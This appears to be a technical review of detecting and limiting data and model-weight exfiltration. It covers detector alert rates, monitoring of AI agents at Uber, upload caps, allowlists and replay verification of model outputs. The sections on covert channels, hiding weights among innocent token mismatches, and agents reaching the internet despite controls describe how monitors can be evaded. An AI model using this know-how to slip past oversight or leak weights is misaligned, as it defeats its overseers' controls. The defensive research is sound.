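General-purpose rules can produce tens of thousands of alerts a day. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) analyses an outside security centre's data on an educational institution with more than 50,000 internal addresses. The institution generated over 28 million alerts from June 2022, which is at least about 30,000 a day if the count ended by the paper's publication in January 2025.

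A detector with a narrow target can produce far fewer alerts for people to investigate. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes a company with tens of thousands of systems and up to 250 billion log events a day. One of its detectors looks for reverse shells, which are outgoing connections that give someone elsewhere a command line on the machine. It produces 0.48 tickets a day for human investigation, or fewer than 2.5 per 100,000 machine-days if there are at least 20,000 systems.

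One harmless activity can cause most of a detector's false alarms. *Effective Pivot Attack Detection via System and Network Information* (2026) tests a detector called Stitch, which looks for intruders using one server to reach another. On a shared university server, it averaged nine alarms a day for almost four weeks because several users were reaching a database through that server. All other activity caused only five false alarms. Nine alarms a day from one machine is a lot, even though the false alarm rate was only 0.005%. Stitch also raised 38 alarms in 32 days on a public web server. At that rate, a thousand such servers would produce about 1,200 a day.

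Some newer systems have high reported precision because other tools have already narrowed the search. According to *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its detector's alarms and judged 80.1% correct. The detector looks for missing parts of incidents already under investigation, where attacks are far more common than in raw traffic.

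Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, monitored AI agents directly at Uber for more than ten months. Their system covered over 7,200 machines and eventually more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. It reads the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls from files on the machine, so it has much more evidence than a network monitor. One language model screens every session, and a second examines the suspicious ones with access to company policies and the source code of the agent's tools. Analysts judged 34% of the alarms to be true and 49% false. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had caused them.

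The most common true alarms were for passwords or keys that had left the company's network. Analysts soon had too many of these to review by hand, and the keys were often already exposed by the time an analyst saw the alarm. Uber therefore added a filter that searches prompts for keys and can block them before they reach the agent. It found 206 real keys and raised 6 false alarms in hundreds of thousands of sessions, a precision of 97%.

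If there were 300,000 sessions, the filter's false alarm rate was 1 in 50,000, more than 2,000 times the rate the example company needs. Precision was high because exposed keys were common, at least one for about every 5,000 sessions. At the example company's base rate of 1 in 100 million, the same filter's precision would be about 0.05%. Judging by the Uber figures, though, careless key leaks seem frequent enough for a simple pattern check to work well.

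### Applying these rates to the example company

The table applies the older results to the example company's 1,000 machines, with one attempt every 100 days. It assumes that the rates stay the same and that each attempt is of the kind the detector looks for. For Google, the table counts one person's day as one machine-day.

| Detector | False alarms per 100,000 machine-days | Detection | Precision |
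|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookups at the industrial laboratory | 2.9 | Everything above 4 kB a day to one domain | 26% |
| Staff activity at Google, ten checks a day | Under 10 | 3 or 4 of 15 volunteers | 2% to 3% |
| Upload ranking, top 5 | 50 | At least half of 2 GB uploads from a typical machine | 1% to 2% |
| Logins at Dropbox | 390 | 309 of 327 attacks, nearly all simulated | 0.2% |
| Upload ranking, top 50 | 500 | At least half of 200 MB uploads from a typical machine | 0.1% to 0.2% |

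None of the detectors reaches 50% precision. Yet even the last one, which would classify 1,000 machines a day instead of a million sessions, would raise only about five alarms a day, which one analyst could probably check. It is doubtful, though, whether these detectors would still catch anything.

Most of the systems that raise few alarms look for one well-defined behaviour, combine evidence over a day or longer, and exclude activity whose causes people have already checked and found innocent. Several also rank what remains and report only as many alerts as the budget allows. AI agents would affect each of these methods differently.

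### Whether the methods would work for agents

A narrow definition should carry over best, because it depends least on what is normal. An agent that visits forty unfamiliar sites may send very little information in its lookups to any one of them, so new sites alone would not trigger the lookup limit. The list of cleared domains could be less useful, because new tasks keep bringing new domains. If agents never settled into a stable set of domains, alarms might stay near their first-week level, which was roughly 10 to 33 per 100,000 machine-days at the three sites. A machine running 1,000 agent sessions would also be much busier than a laboratory computer at the industrial site, which made about 4,700 lookups a day.

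Comparing a machine's uploads with its own past will probably work less well. Agent runs in the ANT recordings averaged between 10 and 65 megabytes of traffic, so 1,000 runs a day would move 10 to 65 gigabytes, counting uploads and downloads together. A stolen document would be too small to notice in that total, although a terabyte of weights would still stand out. Comparing runs of the same task with one another would give the company a better baseline, but it would not help with a new kind of task.

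Removing innocent causes is riskier. Facade discards behaviour that several people share, on the assumption that compromising many people is much harder than compromising one. That assumption fails for copies of one model, and a filter like this might have discarded the activity of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident as normal. Hopper has a similar problem because some of its filters remove frequent, automated logins by accounts that don't belong to an employee, and many agents would use such accounts. Dropbox's security team reviews the filters before using them, so a company with agents could keep those accounts in, but it would get more alarms.

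Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade does not apply to AI agents, because it describes people by their coworkers and agents have none. They think the training method could be adapted, but how to represent an agent in the model remains an open question.

Exceptions also stay in place after the reason for them is gone. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of detection rule collections, finds that exceptions added to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist. An exception for a backup tool may make sense when only people use the tool, but much less sense once an agent can run it.

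Ranking doesn't require assuming what volume is safe, so a company can easily rank agent sessions too. But an analyst can miss a real attempt on a day when many new jobs start at once. If twenty of those jobs look strange and the analyst checks only the top five, an attempt ranked sixth goes unseen, even though it would have ranked first on a quiet day.

### Missed attempts are unknown

Analysts can check whether an alarm is false, but nobody checks the millions of sessions that raise no alarm. Live studies therefore measure false alarms fairly well but have to estimate the detection rate from attempts testers planted. The lookup limit is a partial exception because its guarantee comes from the mathematics of compression, but that guarantee doesn't cover smaller transfers or other routes.

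Planted attempts can easily resemble what the detector was built to find. Hopper's simulated attackers all moved by logging in with stolen credentials, and they started from only 50 employees' machines, so the 326 attacks are far from independent. The red team's attack is better evidence because Ho and colleagues finalized the detector's settings before looking at the attack, but it is only one attack. Google's volunteers had more freedom, and Facade found far fewer of them. That freedom may partly explain the gap, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

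A system's measured detection rate can depend heavily on which attacks are tested. In its own benchmark, Uber's system caught 28 of 42 attacks (67%) and flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks. It caught all five attempts to bypass security controls but only one of five attempts to abuse permissions the agent already had, so a test limited to one of these types would have reported a detection rate of either 100% or 20%.

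## Limits on how much can leave and where it can go

The detectors on live networks raised few alarms, but nobody knows how many attempts they missed. An organisation can rely on them less by making exfiltration slow or impossible even when nobody notices it. A volume cap limits how much data can leave in a given time, and an allowlist limits where it can go. Analysts don't have to judge each session for either control to work, though both can interfere with legitimate work.

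### From isolation to tolerable leaks

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. He observed that wrong answers reveal a program that does its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no evidence.

Lampson described several ways a program can leak data. It can write to storage that others can read. It can also misuse a legitimate channel, such as the bill it sends for its services, or a covert channel, such as its effect on the computer's speed. Total isolation would prevent these leaks, but Lampson called it impractical because the program could not call on any other program, including the operating system. Controlling every covert channel might also take a lot of resources. For customers who can accept some leakage, he mentioned limiting how much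 information the covert channels can carry, which would take fewer resources.

According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing storage and legitimate channels has little effect on a system's efficiency, but closing covert channels seems to slow the system unreasonably.

The US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) combined limits on covert channels with monitoring. It considered a covert channel too fast above 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and acceptable in most settings below 1 bit per second. Where possible, the system also had to be able to record the use of any channel faster than 1 bit in ten seconds.

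At 1 bit per second, sending out a 40-byte key takes a little over five minutes, and sending out a terabyte of weights takes about 250,000 years.

### Upload limits for model weights

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt applied the idea to AI by proposing a limit on the total amount of data that can leave the data centre where a model runs. Even an intruder who controlled every computer inside could not send out more than the limit. Counting bytes is also much simpler than judging intent. The operator can attach several independent meters, built from different hardware, to the same cable, and can choose a cable that is physically incapable of high upload speeds.

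Limiting uploads is difficult because the model's answers have to leave too. Greenblatt expected the total output of a company's best model to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself, and perhaps about the same size. He reasoned that a company expecting far more use than that would do better to spend more on training a better model. A reply to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* calls this similarity in scale a core assumption of the method.

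He suggested several ways to reduce the output. The data centre need not send users' prompts back to them, and it can keep discarded drafts and internal reasoning inside. The company can also compress the answers by running one copy of a weaker model, whose loss it could accept, inside the data centre and another outside. The outgoing message then only has to correct the weaker model's predictions.

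Greenblatt's example is a future 100-terabyte model that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of 8 billion people. The result depends heavily on the compression:

| Size of each token on the way out | Total output | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes, roughly plain text | 3,200 TB | 32 times as large |
| 1 bit | 100 TB | The same size |
| 0.1 bits, Greenblatt's optimistic figure | 10 TB | One tenth as large |

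In an experiment with small models, his colleague Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token. Greenblatt thought getting below 0.1 was unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably. Judging by the experiment, the favourable result in the last row therefore needs better compression than seems readily available.

Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply stop anyone from extracting the weights without physical access, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

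The 25% figure looks optimistic for a model with heavy public use. In the example from Rinberg and colleagues, the model's answers in one day contain as much data as its weights, so a cap set at normal traffic would let all the weights out in a day. Reducing output a hundredfold would only extend that to 100 days. Coding agents add to the traffic because they often have to send commands to the user's machine at every step.

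### How a cap helps a weak detector

A cap that only delays a theft can still be valuable because it gives detectors more time. The minimum time for a transfer is its size divided by the permitted rate. Lowering the cap from 1 terabyte a day to 10 gigabytes a day (a steady rate of just under 1 megabit per second) increases the minimum time to send one terabyte from one day to 100 days.

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector has a 2% chance of catching the transfer each day, independently of the other days. Its chance of catching the transfer within n days is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume 0.1% a day and call the value highly situational.

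| Permitted volume per day | Days for 1 TB | Chance of detection at 2% a day | Chance of detection at 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 100 GB | 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 10 GB | 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 1 GB | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A cap of 10 gigabytes a day would spread a theft over more days, so a detector that would almost certainly miss the theft if it took one day will probably catch it. The times in the table may be too long, because published work shows that compression can greatly reduce the amount of data that would have to move.

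The cap also leaves time to respond. If an analyst needs three days to investigate an alarm, at most 30 gigabytes, or 3% of the model, leave during the investigation. At 1 terabyte a day, the whole model could leave before anyone opens the alert. An alarm on day 99 would be nearly useless, but the chance of detection is already 64% by day 50. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, which would make even a fairly late alarm worthwhile.

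A longer transfer also improves precision because it gives the same detector more days to catch the attempt. At the example company, a detector that flags 1 innocent machine-day in 10,000 raises about ten false alarms across 1,000 machines over 100 days. If the one attempt lasts a single day, the detector has a 2% chance of catching it, and about 0.2% of its alarms are true. If the cap stretches the attempt to 100 days, the chance of catching it rises to 87% and precision to about 8%, counting only the first true alarm.

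### When one day's miss predicts the next

All of these gains depend on the days being independent, which is probably the weakest part of the calculation. A detector that cannot recognise a transfer on Monday may be just as unable to recognise it on Tuesday. Each row in the next table has the same 2% chance of detection on the first day.

| How the detector behaves | Within 1 day | Within 100 days |
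|---|---|---|
| It has an independent 2% chance every day | 2% | 87% |
| It is blind to half of all transfers and has a 4% daily chance with the rest | 2% | 49% |
| It notices 2% of transfers at once and never notices the others | 2% | 2% |

A one-day test cannot distinguish these detectors. The company would have to run planted transfers for weeks and check whether the detector eventually flags the ones it missed at first.

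The chance of detection may also depend on how much data leaves each day. Suppose a detector has a 2% chance of flagging a 1-terabyte transfer made in one day, and this chance falls in proportion to the daily volume. If a cap limits the transfer to 10 gigabytes a day, the daily chance is 0.02%, which adds up to about 2% over the 100 days needed. The cap would then allow more time for an investigation, but the investigation would probably not start because the transfer would probably not be detected. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the effect of an attacker's activity on detection.

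In practice, the loss is probably smaller than that. Tightening the cap also shrinks the normal traffic around a transfer, so the same 10 gigabytes stand out more. An intruder who used the entire allowance would crowd out responses to customers, and someone would notice the service failing.

A company can make the chance of detection on each day more independent of other days by adding random inspections. If it thoroughly examines 20 of its 1,000 machines each day, chosen at random, a transfer from one machine has a 2% chance of being inspected every day, whatever happened the day before. The 87% then holds as long as a thorough examination reliably recognises the theft. Twenty examinations a day is a lot of work, but the number is fixed, so the company can plan for it.

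### What the security levels require

The research institute RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and defined five security levels, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the one before. As the FAR.AI talk *Security* summarises it, level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 2 is meant to stop professionals who attack opportunistically. Level 3 should stop most criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

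Hardware-enforced limits on the output rate first appear at level 4, where RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware to protect the most critical points. At level 5, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach that level.

Some of the experts considered output limits an incredibly useful way to prevent theft with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Both sides could be right about different systems. A research cluster that sends out a few gigabytes of results can work under a tight cap much more easily than a service that sends answers to millions of people.

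*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed version of the idea. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and it builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls. One of these, SC-7(10), requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests. NIST's commentary lists many detection methods, such as looking for unusual volumes of traffic.

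The draft also keeps weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building, and uses hardware to cap how much data can leave them. The cap should prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected", with monitoring as an additional safeguard. Thiergart and colleagues give no number for the cap, because the right limit depends on the model's size and the attackers a company expects. They add that a company needs other controls if the model is not much larger than the output that has to leave, which is the condition Greenblatt worried about.

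To keep the output small, the draft suggests moving data-heavy work into the enclave, removing the model's reasoning from its answers, and sending out only summaries of results. Anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which would normally exchange huge amounts of data over a network, and the draft leaves that problem open.

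The draft by Thiergart and colleagues largely avoids the problem of public traffic because its enclaves are part of a larger network with no outside connections. It is written for a company whose best model mainly does AI research internally. AI models run their experiments outside the enclaves, so an agent that oversteps its task does not start on the same isolated network as the weights. The draft counts misaligned models among the insider threats, but this version has no measures designed specifically for them.

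### Anthropic's cap and the doubts about insiders

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a rare public example of a company using such limits on a commercial model. Anthropic introduced bandwidth controls with Claude Opus 4, among more than 100 new security controls. It calls them more unusual and experimental than many of the others, which follow established practice. To set the limits, staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's internal systems, which also helped them detect and respond to threats. Anthropic sees the bandwidth controls as a step towards isolated networks for model weights, if those become necessary.

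The report does not give the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how many days a theft would take. It also gives no detection rate or number of false alarms. The controls show that a company can impose some form of cap while serving the public, but not that the cap is tight enough to stop a theft.

The protections are meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and employees without access to the systems that process weights. They are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have access to those systems or can request it. Anthropic excluded these insiders in a policy update on 14 May 2025, shortly before it launched the model.

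Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Claude in their data centres. Critics argued that an espionage team with an executive's support could get physical access to the machines there and extract the weights, although Anthropic's policy promised protection against corporate espionage. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the protections cover every cloud environment. Another employee said the policy excluded this scenario because such people would count as insiders, but agreed to push for clearer wording in the next version.

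The technical disagreement is harder to settle. One reply cited Amazon's servers, which are designed so that Amazon's own staff cannot read customers' data. The critics answered that people with unlimited physical access have repeatedly defeated such protections. According to Anthropic's report, partners must have equivalent security controls. The nine examples it lists include audit logs and insider-threat protections but not bandwidth limits, though the general requirement may cover those.

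A network cap cannot stop someone from carrying a copy out of the building on a disk. It also relies on the people who can change its settings being trustworthy, and in a rented data centre some of them may work for another company. For this threat, Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve each employee's request for access to the weights probably matters more than the cap. Greenblatt accepted that a cap does not prevent physical theft, but he thought that forcing thieves to attempt it would already be a big improvement.

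### What a cap cannot protect

The table shows how long a cap of 10 gigabytes a day would hold back secrets of different sizes.

| What leaves | Size | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| An access key | 40 bytes | Less than a millisecond |
| A set of documents | 10 MB | About a minute and a half |
| An archive of source code | 2 GB | About five hours |
| Model weights | 1 TB | 100 days |

A cap tight enough to delay the documents by 100 days would limit the machine to 100 kilobytes a day. Agent runs in the ANT recordings moved far more data than that on average, counting downloads, so very few agents could work under such a cap.

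Some of an AI company's most valuable secrets are also small. Algorithmic insights, the ideas behind better models, can leak through conversations or visible screens, according to a later RAND report. RAND considers them harder to protect than weights, partly because so many people and systems hold pieces of them.

A cap also does not separate innocent traffic from harmful traffic within the limit, so it would not stop data hidden in a model's answers, which Rinberg and colleagues study. An intruder who controls the servers may not need to take the weights, because they could use the model there. Greenblatt considered that less harmful than losing the weights, but still a serious problem.

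### Allowlists and shared destinations

For keys and documents, the destination matters more than the volume. If an agent follows a hidden instruction on a web page and tries to send a password to a server that is not on the allowlist, the connection fails however small the password is, and the defender doesn't need to recognise the password or the instruction.

An allowlist can also strengthen the detectors described earlier. The limit on name lookups that Paxson and colleagues tested, 4 kilobytes a day, applies to each domain separately. If the organisation's name server forwards lookups for only 20 approved domains, at most 80 kilobytes a day can leave through lookups without raising an alarm, which is still more than enough to send out a key.

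Data can still leak through an allowlist because an approved destination may pass it on. Lampson described this problem in 1973, writing that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. A website on an allowlist is like that second program. The organisation has approved the site, but it usually cannot control what the site stores or who can read it.

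Shared services are the most common example. A cloud storage provider may hold the organisation's files at the same web address as those of millions of other customers. Code-hosting sites, messaging tools and online documents also let many people read and write in one place. A rule that checks only the address cannot distinguish the organisation's account from anyone else's. To do that, the organisation generally needs a decrypting proxy or an arrangement with the service.

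Internal services can have the same weakness. A server that fetches software packages for a sandbox is connected to the outside, so the sandbox is only as closed as that server. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet despite controls meant to prevent it. An agent that saves notes between tasks also breaks Lampson's first requirement, that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next. The agent could read a confidential file in a closed session and repeat the contents in a later session with web access.

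Lampson proposed letting the customer, not the confined program, decide what goes into legitimate channels. A modern version would be a package server that accepts only names and versions from a fixed list and writes the outgoing request itself. It could also keep approved packages in a local store, so most requests never leave the network. This leaves an agent much less room to send data of its own choosing, but it only works for routine requests that the organisation can list in advance.

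An allowlist burdens users rather than analysts. If 5% of the example company's million daily sessions need a site that is not on the list, 50,000 tasks a day will fail or finish without information they needed. Staff will ask for exceptions, and each shared service added to the list is another route by which data could leave. A blocked connection alone is weak evidence of an attempt to send data out, because most blocked connections will come from agents looking for ordinary web pages.

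An agent that fixes bugs in one codebase may need only a handful of destinations, so a strict allowlist suits it well. An agent that compares forty unfamiliar suppliers needs much of the open web, so the company can protect that agent's sessions better by keeping keys and confidential files out of them.

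## Experiments that replay model output to find hidden data

An AI company's inference server has to send answers to users, so neither an allowlist nor a workable volume cap can stop an intruder who hides pieces of the weights in those answers. But the company owns the model, so it can use replay verification, which means running the same request again on a trusted machine and comparing the result with what the server sent. Any unexplained difference is suspicious, so the company doesn't have to recognise the hidden message itself.

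### How a replay works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks a token partly at random. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers.

Many serving programs use the Gumbel-Max method, which adds a random amount to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

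chosen token = the token i with the largest lᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here lᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the random number generated from the seed, and T is the temperature, which controls how much the randomness matters. Given the model, the prompt and the seed, only one token is correct at each position.

The check has four steps:

1. A trusted machine between the server and the users logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the model version.
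2. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random, in a way the intruder can't predict.
3. It feeds the prompt and the whole served answer to a trusted copy of the model, which computes the scores for every position in one pass.
4. It regenerates the random amounts from the seed, works out which token should have won at each position, and compares that token with the one the server sent.

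In step 3, the verification server keeps the served answer as context even after a mismatch. Otherwise, one early difference could make the replay produce different text, and nearly everything after it would mismatch too. The single pass also uses less GPU time than generating the answer again, because it often processes tokens three to five times as fast (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*). The saving is probably smaller for agents that read long documents and write short replies, because the replay has to read the documents again.

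A company can replay a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. At a terabyte of text a day and 2 kilobytes per answer, the larger sample is 0.0025% of one day's answers. Recognising the bad answers in the sample by comparing them with their replays is much harder.

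### Why innocent answers fail the comparison

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. On the chips that run language models, the order of additions depends partly on how many other requests the chip is processing. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model outputs when two tokens have almost the same total.

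Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even at temperature zero, which turns off random sampling. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs of the same model on the same input matched the first run token for token.

Engineers can remove much of this noise, but doing so slows the service. Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* that servers combine requests into batches of varying size, and that turning this off severely reduces throughput. Engineers can instead write numerical routines that give the same result for any batch size, but these add a fixed overhead. With such routines and identical hardware, the verification server could require an exact match. A company that is very worried about its weights might accept the slower service.

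Karvonen and colleagues measured the noise in three models, with roughly 400,000 to 800,000 tokens per setup. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, about 99% of tokens matched the replay in every setup with no hidden data. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly all matched when the server and verifier had the same setup, 97% to 98% matched when the chip type or number of chips differed, and 95% matched when the serving software differed. The paper's summary figure of over 98% is therefore slightly too high for this model when the setups differ.

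A high match rate is also weaker evidence of a correct replay than it seems. Even when the verifier used the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, because at most positions one token is far more likely than the rest.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore score how far each served token falls short of the correct one, then average the scores over many tokens. They tested this method on misconfigured servers whose output contained no hidden data. With a few hundred tokens, it could reliably detect a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. Detecting a subtler loss of precision in the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the baseline for Qwen3-30B-A3B included several kinds of chip, the standard score missed a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. With matching hardware, it detected the change within a few thousand tokens.

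A company should therefore replay answers on the same kind of hardware and software that produced them. But an intruder who has found a flaw in one system may then be able to use it on the other.

DiFR also includes a method that compares the model's internal calculations, which needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights. But it doesn't check how the server chose its tokens. A server could output any text and still supply matching internal values, so this method alone can't rule out hidden data. Neither method has been tried with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject.

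### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues define the problem as a game. A referee draws a random string of bits to represent the weights. The intruder on the server knows the string and produces an answer, which a "warden" inspects and may flag. If the warden doesn't flag it, an accomplice outside tries to recover the string from the answer. The game has two versions, which differ in whether the accomplice knows the seed.

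The warden's rule has two error limits. It may flag an innocent answer with probability at most α, and the accomplice's chance of success may exceed that of a blind guess by at most ε. Both limits must hold for every possible intruder within the rules, which is a much stronger requirement than catching the attacks a tester thought of.

An older theorem shows that, if ordinary cryptography works, someone can hide a message in random-looking text so that no efficient detector can recognise it. The warden therefore has to reduce the number of acceptable answers, and knowing the seed reduces it almost to one.

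The guarantees depend on several trust assumptions:

- The verification server runs the correct code and isn't itself a route for leaks.
- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- The intruder can't predict or influence which answers the company will check.
- The intruder can't choose or bias the random numbers.
- Every answer belongs to a logged request, and no information leaves by another route, such as the timing of replies or a stolen disk.

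The paper's threat model lets outside users choose the random seed, but its detailed assumptions forbid it. Rinberg and colleagues say the guarantees weaken sharply if an intruder can influence the randomness, and they advise companies not to let users set seeds. It therefore seems safer to read the paper as assuming that users cannot choose the seed.

Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust a second machine, because they let someone check a calculation without having the weights. But producing them is still far too slow for a public service. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *Seal, Then Sample* reports that a proof took about 13.9 hours per inference to produce and 46 seconds to check.

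### How fast weights could still leak

Replay verification can't stop leaks entirely, because an intruder can hide data among the mismatches that occur even when nobody is leaking anything. Rinberg and colleagues derive limits on how fast data can leak in three setups.

In the first arrangement, the accomplice knows the seed, so the limit depends on how many different answers the warden accepts. In the other two, the accomplice does not know the seed, and each random number is generated from the text so far. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. If the intruder has limited time to search for convenient answers, the limit is then roughly 0.02 bits per token.

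The strictest arrangement keeps the random numbers on a trusted machine, which releases them one token at a time. Its leakage limit should be no higher than 0.02 bits. The printed formula gives 0.86 bits with the same inputs, which is probably an error because it would make the strictest arrangement look the leakiest. The 2% of positions with a choice is an average over ordinary prompts, and the share may be higher for other prompts.

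The experiments used 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens from four models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a smaller Qwen model. Rinberg and colleagues counted the tokens that the check would accept at each position, without simulating a particular intruder. This count gives an upper limit on how much information any intruder could put there.

The rule sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if it is plausible given the seed. An implausible token is suspicious if it is among the model's few highest-scoring choices, and dangerous if it is not. The check for high-scoring choices was needed because about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B got the worst possible plausibility score.

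For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rule cut the information that could leak by more than 99.5%, so a one-day transfer would take more than 200 days. The results were only slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

The starting point of one day assumes traffic of a terabyte a day. If the daily traffic were instead 1,000 gigabits, which is 125 gigabytes, the same transfer would take eight days without any check. The paper's summary and sampling calculation both use terabytes, so the intended unit is almost certainly bytes.

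The abstract gives a false alarm rate below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 tokens. The charts show the rate in percent, so 10⁻² on that axis also means 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 100. This estimate rests on few false alarms, because the 500 answers contained at most 250,000 tokens and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce at most 25.

The slowdown also depends on what the company does with suspicious tokens. The main results cover only settings that label fewer than 0.5% of innocent tokens suspicious. If the company reacts only to dangerous tokens, an intruder can send a larger share of suspicious tokens than that.

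### How small error rates add up

At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens, a 500-token answer has about a 5% chance of containing a false flag. In 250 such answers, the expected number of false flags is 12.5, and the chance of seeing none is about 4 in a million. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day, at 4 bytes per token, would get 25 million false flags a day if it checked everything.

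Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the flags, because the right method depends on whether a company wants to judge users, requests or machines. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. They built 1,000 innocent streams of 250 answers for each of four models. The rule flagged 98.4% of the streams for one model and all of them for the other three.

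The 98.4% figure would result if four of the 250 innocent answers in that model's test contained a dangerous token. The test had about 52,000 tokens, so the rate would be roughly 1 in 13,000, which supports the reading of 0.01% over 1%.

Waiting for several flags helps, but each check against a fixed threshold is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a company counts flags each day and sets the threshold so that a day with no attempts has a 1% chance of exceeding it. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 97%.

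### A running score of the evidence

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use an e-process, a running score that a company can check after every answer without increasing its overall risk of a false alarm. It works like betting that the server isn't innocent. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on each answer. If the server is innocent, the bets are fair or slightly unfavourable, so large winnings are strong evidence that it isn't.

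The score is based on whether each answer contains a mismatch at a position where the gap between the two leading tokens was at least a certain size. Counting every mismatch would be a poor choice, because 41% to 87% of innocent answers contained at least one, depending on the model. Innocent mismatches occurred at roughly 10% to 40% of positions where the two leading tokens were almost level, but at fewer than 0.1% of positions where the gap was wide.

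The company first measures how often the event occurs in innocent answers and calculates a cautious upper limit, q. After each new answer, it updates the score:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The stake, λ, depends only on earlier answers. It is zero unless the event has been occurring at a rate above q, and it can't exceed 0.5/q, so a single answer can't cut the score by more than half.

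Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 4. An answer with the event multiplies the score by 4.6, and an answer without it multiplies the score by 0.6. If the event occurs in 10% of answers, the average factor is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If it occurs in half of the answers, the score typically passes 200 after ten or eleven answers.

The method raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 1 and whose expected value never rises has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200. If the chance were higher, a bettor who stopped on reaching 200 would profit on average from bets with no average profit. The limit of q may also be too low by chance, and the method keeps that risk to at most another 0.5%. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

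Nobody knows in advance which gap size will reveal a leak, so the monitor calculates seven scores with different minimum gaps and averages them. Averaging delays detection only slightly. If only one of the seven scores grows, it has to reach 1,400 instead of 200, which takes about 14 answers in the example.

The monitor's sensitivity depends on the number of innocent answers used to set q. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 per model. Even if an event never occurs in 125 answers, the upper limit their formula gives for its rate is 5.6%. With 12,500 answers and no events, the limit would be about 0.06%, so a much smaller excess would count as evidence. A real service could easily collect that many answers, so the published results may understate what the method can do.

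### Results with and without the seed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a sender that doesn't know the seed and one that does. The first case requires the company to keep the random numbers away from the compromised part of the server. The researchers treat the second case as a stress test because they don't assume that the seed stays secret once an intruder controls the whole server.

The monitor caught every stream from senders without the seed. For three leak rates, in bits per token, the table shows the median number of answers before the alarm for these senders, and the share of streams caught within 250 answers for senders with the seed.

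| Model | Without the seed | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 answers | 0% at 0.0069 | 46% at 0.0182 | 100% at 0.0357 |
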